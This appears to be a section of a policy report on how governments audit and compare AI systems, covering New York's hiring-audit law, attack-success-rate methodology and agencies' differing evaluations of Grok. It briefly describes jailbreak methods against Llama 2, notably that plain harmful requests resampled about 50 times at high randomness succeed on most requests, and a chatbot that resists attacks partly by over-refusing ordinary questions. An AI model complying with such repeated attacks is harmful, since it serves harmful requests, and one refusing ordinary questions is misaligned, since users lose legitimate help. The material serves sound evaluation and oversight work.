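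They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives a similarly small total of 19 published audits for the law's first six months.

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but a missing audit need not be a violation. The study lists seven possible explanations:

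1. The employer doesn't use an automated hiring tool.
2. It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
4. It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
5. It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
6. It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
7. It has published the documents where the students didn't find them.

Some of the employers without an audit are complying with the law and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". If only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers, 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 90%. If 200 did, the rate would be 9%. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well be right, because an employer can use the same software as a competitor but fall outside the law by giving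 its score less weight.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning level in employment law. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help someone sue. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a low ratio. If 54 of the other 60 publish but only 2 of the 40 do, 96% of the published audits will show no low ratio. The study can't prove that employers published selectively. It did find one that had taken down an audit with low ratios, but that employer may have stopped using the tool.

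#### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, had been ineffective from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

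The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The staff found at least 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one problem. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

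All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so both reviews covered firms that had made some effort to comply and provide no evidence about those that published nothing. The 17 findings are only potential violations, and several could concern one company. Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without a complaint. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does.

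The city's supervision of its own AI has a similar weakness. A separate state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Complete files with weak evidence

A reviewer can count completed fields quickly, but an official who has to sign needs to know what is in them. The approval file for the invented housing-allowance chatbot could be complete and still hide every problem the agency found:

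| Field | Entry that would count as complete | What the signer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Yes | Which tests, on which version, with how many failures |
| Resistance to attack | 2% of attacks succeeded | The vendor had seen the same 500 messages before repairing the filter |
| Bias | Impact ratio of 0.95 | The chatbot wrongly turned away 5% of eligible households in English and 12% in Spanish |
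| Independent review | Completed | The reviewer warned that the bias audit was older than the filter |

None of these entries is false, but the last is the most misleading, because "completed" could describe a review that approved the system or one that found a serious gap. A summary that omits the test configuration is similarly misleading, because readers can't tell whether the results apply to the system now in use.

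GAO examined federal agencies' assessments of the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. No agency had measured risk by combining how much harm an event would do with how likely it was, so the agencies couldn't fully match their safeguards to the risks. They had only 90 days for the first round, and the guidance from DHS didn't cover everything they needed to do, so a form with better questions might have produced better answers.

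Agencies can also complete a field by entering "not applicable". DHS did this in the appeals field for the airport screening tool it had reclassified as high-impact. Bowman objected that a mistake could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel. OMB requires an appeal only "when appropriate", so the entry may be defensible, but readers need to know DHS's reason to judge it.

The value of an independent review depends partly on whom the reviewer works for. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors whom the organisation hires, and third parties it neither employs nor pays. OMB accepts an internal reviewer, who may report to the manager who wants the system running or have to work with the project team next year. New York requires an outside auditor, but the employer chooses and pays them. The Comptroller, whom neither the employers nor the city department employed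 or paid, found many more problems than the department had in the same published audits.

An independent reviewer may not understand the work. A claims specialist from the housing agency would notice a wrong rule about rent that a visiting statistician would miss. An agency can use the specialist as a reviewer and have someone outside the programme choose and assess them. It can also check each reviewer's record. If a reviewer has examined 40 assessments without raising a concern, either the assessments are unusually good or the reviews are too lenient, and a second person could re-examine five of the assessments to find out which.

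### Whether the records change decisions

Some decisions changed around the deadlines. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York City jobs to comply with the law. The employer's change is clear evidence that the law had an effect, but not that hiring became fairer, because the managers who now screen those applicants may be more biased than the software was.

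Retirements are harder to interpret. By July, ICE had retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. It had also retired the CV-screening tool after a few months. The required tests may have revealed a fault, or ICE may have found the tools unhelpful or too expensive. DHS had not answered FedScoop's questions when its article appeared. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't worked as intended.

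The effect of the VA inspectors' review is better documented. The inspectors warned the department about patient safety in January 2026, five months before their full report. The VA then increased contact between its AI teams and its patient safety centre, and began working with the Defense Health Agency to let staff report AI-related events through the existing system for medical errors. If clinicians report events this way, the department will have its first routine record of harm from the chatbots, including errors that no test before deployment covered.

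## Comparing results across systems and agencies

Test results may not be comparable even when agencies keep complete records, because the results depend on what each tester counted as an attack, how often they tried and how they judged the answers. If one chatbot resisted 95% of attacks and another only 60%, an official would need to know these details to tell whether the figures support buying the first.

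### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Microsoft researchers, sets out conditions under which it makes sense to compare attack success rates. It starts with a medical example. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is using these percentages to estimate how future patients would fare on each treatment. If the trial had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would not be valid, however many patients took part.

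An attack success rate is also an estimate. It estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack will achieve a certain kind of goal, and testers have to specify three things before that probability means anything:

- the criterion for success, meaning exactly which answers count as harmful
- the goals that attackers might have, and how common each one is
- the conditions, such as what the attackers know, what tools they have and how often they can try

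Chouldechova and colleagues call a comparison conceptually coherent if it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities of success. Both tests must therefore define success the same way and use matching conditions. They also require measurement validity, which means that the prompts and grader used give an accurate estimate of each probability. A larger sample can't make up for failing either requirement, because it only reduces the effect of chance.

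#### One attempt against 392

One published study compared two ways to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, generation exploitation, and 31% for an older method, GCG.

GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The study ran 500 steps of this search for each request and then graded a single answer. Generation exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The study took eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and counted the request as a success if the grader found the answer that a scoring model rated most promising to be harmful. Even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two methods' success rates measure different things.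 A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the strings produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 requests, taking 49 answers to each request at every setting. About 20% of single answers were harmful, and this share hardly changed between settings except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness. With little randomness, the model answers a request in much the same way each time, so further attempts add little. More randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one attempt, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which can make at least one success probable over 49 attempts.

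Repetition alone may explain much of the success of elaborate attacks. An earlier study compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request, with sending the plain request once. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests against a small version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with the model's output set to be highly random, and succeeded on 83%. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods in the earlier study scored below 60%. A vendor who reports that its product withstood a sophisticated attack should therefore also report the success rate when plain requests are repeated 50 times.

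#### Five per cent and forty per cent

Suppose two agencies use the same goals, attack method and grader. One makes a single attempt per goal and reports an attack success rate of 5%. The other makes ten attempts per goal and reports 40%. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of at least one success in ten attempts, so both results could come from the same system.

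They fit only if the attempts are independent and every goal is equally easy to achieve. All of these systems would score 5% on a single attempt:

| How often an attempt works | One attempt per goal | Ten attempts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time for every goal | 5% | 40% |
| 10% of the time for half the goals, never for the rest | 5% | 33% |
| Always for 5% of the goals, never for the rest | 5% | 5% |

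A system that scores 40% with ten independent attempts could have a single-attempt rate anywhere from 5% to 40%. If some goals are easier than others, as they were in CAISI's hijacking tests, the rate is above 5%, and the system that scored 40% is probably the weaker one after all.

The agency that made ten attempts could settle the matter by reporting how many of its first attempts succeeded. This takes minutes if it logged every attempt; otherwise, it would have to rerun the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

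An unequal comparison can still be useful when the direction of the bias is clear. If one system fails on 40% of goals after a single attempt and another fails on only 5% after ten, the second system is more resistant to that attack, because the extra attempts can only have raised its failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, so a comparison that doesn't meet them may still be meaningful.

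#### The same prompts and the same grader

Testing systems under identical conditions doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The study of 17 attack methods used 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which few people would consider dangerous. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The study had presented attack success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's safeguards. An agency that used these requests to choose a chatbot might reject the more helpful product.

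A shared grader can also favour one system, even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems that both give harmful answers half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on each, but its measured rate of harmful answers is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This would happen if it caught 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second.

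Real graders have reversed the order of two models. In one published test of an attack, a grader based on fixed rules and a grader based on ChatGPT produced these success rates:

| Model attacked | Rule-based grader | ChatGPT grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 24% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 36% |

The same researchers noticed that their graders often mistook a particular style of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack method. This is their most expensive recommendation, because people have to grade answers to estimate those rates. If each product needs 200 graded answers, comparing five products takes 1,000 for a single attack method.

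The models in these examples are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about products on sale now, but the arithmetic applies to any model. The argument doesn't apply to red-team exercises done only to find and fix failures.

### National institutes running the same test

Government testing bodies have tried together to find ways of making their results comparable. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages.

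*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a larger exercise led by Singapore's institute, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered five kinds of harm, and both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, but so did the reliability of the automated grader. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, better-tested instructions for the grader and clearer guidelines for the people checking it.

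These differences could easily produce a false ranking. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both English and Telugu, and the grader has the following invented error rates. In English, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so the team reports 11%. In Telugu, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 12%, so the team reports 18%. An official who saw only the two results would conclude that the model was less safe in Telugu.

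In a later joint exercise on AI agents, the institutes focused on methodological problems rather than the models' scores. That was sensible, but it means the exercise does little to help an agency choose between products.

### Face recognition as a counterexample

Governments have managed to compare competing products in another field, face recognition software, which NIST has evaluated for more than twenty years. Developers send NIST compiled programs, and NIST runs them all on its own computers with the same photographs, which the developers have not seen. To compare how often the programs fail to match two pictures of the same person, NIST sets each program's threshold so that all of them make false matches at the same overall rate.

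In 2019, NIST published results by demographic group for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. It tested them on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people, taken from police files, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others, while missed matches varied much less. Most algorithms made more false matches for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but some algorithms developed in China did not. Buyers could see that the size of the disparity depended on the product, and could ask a vendor why its software did worse than a competitor's.

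NIST's evaluations come close to meeting both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. NIST tests the programs on the same task in the same way and, apart from occasional labelling errors, knows whether two photographs show the same person. As in Britain, error rates in real use may differ, so the results are better evidence about which product to buy than about how many people the product will wrongly identify.

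#### Why chatbots are harder to compare

Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and that grader can introduce errors that differ from product to product. Whether two photographs show the same person, by contrast, is a matter of fact.

NIST keeps a fixed copy of each face recognition program, while the vendor of a commercial chatbot can usually see every test question and change the chatbot halfway through a comparison.

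Chatbots have no equivalent of a common match threshold. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one chatbot and 4% of the time against another, but the first wrongly refuses 2% of ordinary questions and the second 15%. The second may resist more attacks only because it refuses more requests of every kind. If its vendor adjusted it to wrongly refuse only 2% of ordinary questions, attacks might succeed 12% of the time. China's filing standard sets limits for both refusals and harmful answers, but few vendors offer a setting that would let a tester hold one rate constant and compare the other.

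A fixed set of attacks may also target one product's weaknesses better than another's. If testers instead adapt their attacks to each product, the results depend on their skill and on how long they work on each one.

An agency can still use parts of NIST's method. It could ask each vendor for a dated version of its product that won't change during the test, send every product the same private questions in the same week, and remove the product names before people grade the answers. This would give a fair comparison for the agency's own use, though not a general ranking of chatbots.

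### Grok before several agencies

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, offers something close to a natural comparison between agencies. Several of them examined it between 2024 and 2026, and they came to different decisions. Much of the story comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously:

| Date | Event | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The NSA reviews language models and finds security concerns particular to Grok | Unnamed people; the review is classified |
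| September 2025 | GSA offers Grok 4 to agencies after testing it | GSA announced the deal; an unnamed official described the tests |
| By February 2026 | A GSA report warns of Grok's "unsafe compliance" | Journalists quoted the unpublished report |
| February 2026 | Grok is still missing from GSA's own platform | The website showed this; unnamed people gave safety as the main reason |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon agrees to let staff use Grok in classified settings | News reports |
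| May 2026 | The Pentagon announces AI deals for its classified networks, including one with xAI's parent company, SpaceX | Official announcement |
| August 2026 | The Pentagon opens Grok to staff for sensitive unclassified work | Official announcement |

#### GSA's three evaluations

GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try commercial models before buying them. A model has to go through three evaluations first, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*. They cover safety (such as whether the model produces hate speech), performance in answering questions, and resistance to red-teaming. The platform also gives users bias scores for the models.

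In August 2025, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said the agency tests a model without a system prompt to see its neutral behaviour, then with one, and then with a "negative" one, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The method suited Grok well because in July 2025 it had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social network X after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. A test with only the ordinary prompt would probably not have revealed how much a single instruction could change Grok's behaviour.

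The three results need to stay separate in the file. Suppose a model produces hate speech in 1% of tests with the ordinary prompt, 7% without one and 40% with a hostile one. The average, 16%, doesn't describe any configuration an agency would use. A benefits office that controls its own prompt mostly needs the 1% figure, while the 40% shows what could happen if an intruder or a careless employee changed the instructions. Officials have described GSA's process in interviews but have not given the scores or pass marks.

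#### From a purchase agreement to a warning

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 without Grok. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report whose sources believed GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI because of Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI had apologised for the posts and blamed a change to its code. GSA replied that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

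The following month, GSA announced an agreement that lets agencies buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. An official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*) that GSA's safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, trying to reproduce the reported problems, testing for systemic bias and looking for the root cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, but GSA didn't add Grok to USAi.

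The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a later report that a GSA team studying AI sent to senior officials. According to the quoted passage, Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unnamed people told the newspaper that officials had been instructed to put xAI's logo on USAi, although Grok remained unavailable there. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said the agency rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures.

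xAI did not respond to the newspaper. Particle.news' *Pentagon clears Musk's Grok for classified use despite safety warnings*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, says the White House chief of staff called the company after GSA's administrator raised concerns. xAI reportedly replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. If that is right, GSA's warning may not apply in full to the product the Pentagon later received, but only a test of that product would show how far the fixes worked.

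#### The Pentagon's decision

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network and promised leading AI models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon", according to an Associated Press story carried by WYSU (2026). In February, the department agreed to allow Grok in classified settings.

People familiar with the NSA's review told the Wall Street Journal that its conclusion had deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. They also said that the team of Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. According to the newspaper's sources, Johnson stepped down in February partly over concerns that safety had become an afterthought. Asked about this, Johnson pointed to a public farewell message praising the team. Pentagon spokesman Sean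 Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI on board.

In a March letter published by her office (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok as it does in other acquisitions, and how it had dealt with the concerns from GSA and the NSA. The letter relies on press reports for those concerns, so it doesn't independently confirm them. According to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf had already argued that such testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for its four AI contracts of 2025, and that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

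On 1 May the department went ahead and announced deals with SpaceX, Google, Nvidia and other companies for its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than three million staff. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had cleared Impact Level 5, which permits sensitive unclassified data. That level concerns the security of the computing environment and, like a FedRAMP certification, is not evidence of how readily a model complies with harmful requests.

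#### Disagreement about evidence or about risk

Some of the apparent disagreement about evidence disappears once the test configurations are clear. The findings on Grok, for example, do not contradict each other. GSA's safety team could correctly find Grok 4 usable within its guidelines, and another GSA team could correctly find that it complied with unsafe requests when nobody had added safeguards. A private red-teaming company similarly judged Grok 4 "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security instructions in the prompt, according to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*. The NSA's review was about security and took place before Grok 4 existed.

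The agencies also wanted the model for different things. The Wall Street Journal's sources said officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. A model that rarely refuses may be useful for that but a poor choice for a website that answers questions from the public. Contract terms mattered too, since xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in all lawful scenarios and Anthropic had refused to agree to this for Claude. A department could therefore prefer Grok even if it accepted every criticism of Grok's safeguards.

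The public record therefore suggests that the agencies disagreed more about which risks to accept than about how Grok behaves. Parnell's statement did not dispute the warnings. But the Pentagon may have run classified tests that found Grok safer than GSA did, and no published document shows two agencies testing the same version with the same prompts. If the Pentagon had published even a short signed statement listing the evidence it considered and the safeguards it relied on, outsiders could have told whether the responsible official rejected GSA's findings or accepted the risk.

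Civilian agencies have made little use of their permission to buy Grok. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found it in three of more than 400 entries that named a vendor in the 2025 federal inventory, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models. These counts are weak evidence about safety, because many agencies already had Microsoft's software, which includes OpenAI's models, and one Pentagon source told Reuters that colleagues preferred competing tools. A person familiar with a bid to the Department of Veterans Affairs said Grok had not met the department's requirements, but Reuters does not report which ones.

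Weak safeguards are also not unique to Grok, since all four chatbots failed GAO's covert test. But the results are anonymised, so they can't show whether GSA and the NSA were right to single Grok out.

### Using another agency's evidence

If every agency tested every model from scratch, they would waste a lot of money and still produce results that are hard to compare. GSA offers to do much of the work once. Ryan Palmer, who leads its AI architecture, argued in October 2026 that GSA's USAi platform saves agencies months of work on an authority to operate and stops them from "solving the same problems over and over". FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports him saying that GSA handles the "boring" acquisition and testing. Agencies have had to pay for the platform since September.

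How much of GSA's evidence an agency can reuse depends on what GSA tested. Evidence about hosting security carries over well if the agency uses the same service. Tests for hate speech carry over if the agency keeps the same model version, system prompt and filters. GSA can't test whether a chatbot answers questions about one agency's housing allowance correctly, because it doesn't have that agency's rules or claimants. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said that each agency remains responsible for deciding which risks are acceptable.

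An agency can run a small test to check whether another agency's results apply to its own system. Suppose GSA reports that a model gives unacceptable answers to 2% of its test questions. The agency draws 100 of the questions at random, runs them on its own configuration and finds eight unacceptable answers. If the true rate were still 2%, the agency would see eight or more in only about one in a thousand such checks. It should then look for a difference in the prompt, the filters or the grading before it relies on anything else in GSA's file.

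Reuse also spreads mistakes. If 30 agencies rely on one evaluation with a faulty grader, all 30 files contain the same error, so their agreement is not evidence that the result is right. USAi makes such errors harder to notice in one respect, because each agency gets its own copy of the platform and GSA can't see how another agency's staff use it. This protects the agencies' data, but GSA will learn of a failure only if somebody reports it.

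The agency that produces the original evidence may have little experience with the product. The Agriculture Department is sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP's High level, and many other agencies could eventually use the resulting security evidence. Three of the department's IT staff told Reuters that they didn't know of anyone there using Grok. The department can still review encryption and access controls properly, but its sponsorship does not show other agencies that Grok has worked well in practice.

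#### A common record

A shared format would make borrowed results easier to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that the prompts really ask for something harmful, and report the grader's errors for each system. For a test of attacks on a chatbot, agencies could turn this into a record with the following entries:

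| Entry | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Goals, and the rule that makes an answer harmful | Complying with an innocent request counts as a failure |
| Attempts per goal, and how they add up to one result | A rate after ten attempts looks like a rate after one |
| Test configuration | Results without safeguards get applied to a guarded product |
| Attack method, and whether it adapted to the system | A fixed attack passes for a determined attacker |
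| Grader's error rates on this system | A product seems worse because the grader misreads its style |
| Outcome of every attempt | Nobody can recalculate the rate in another way |

With such a record, the agencies that reported 5% and 40% would have seen at once that they had allowed different numbers of attempts, and could have recalculated one rate to match the other. But if one agency tested for leaked personal data and another for false promises of payment, the record would only show more clearly that they should not compare their totals.

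#### Statistical guidance from NIST

NIST has begun to supply the statistical part of a common standard through voluntary guidance. In its January 2025 advice on agent hijacking, it recommended repeating attacks and reporting results for each task. In its 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, it asks evaluators to state their objective, quantify uncertainty and publish enough detail for others to interpret the result.

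NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Reports often confuse the two. Suppose an agency asks a chatbot 100 questions about housing, 50 times each, and the chatbot always gets 80 of them right and the other 20 wrong. Its accuracy on these questions is exactly 80%. But claimants will ask other questions, and the 100 tested are only a sample of what they might ask, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the wider range runs from about 72% to 88%. An analyst who treated the 5,000 answers as independent would report an interval of 79% to 81%, and might conclude that a rival product that scored 84% was clearly better.

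Comparisons are more precise when agencies use the same questions. Suppose two agencies each test a chatbot on 100 questions, and one chatbot gets 10 wrong and the other 16. If the agencies wrote their own questions, chance could easily explain the difference. If they used the same 100, and the second chatbot failed the same 10 as the first plus six more, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Sharing questions can therefore improve a comparison more than a larger budget would. Shared questions also leak sooner, because more vendors see them, so a central body such as GSA would need to keep writing new ones. It would also need to run old and new questions side by side for a while to keep the results comparable from year to year.
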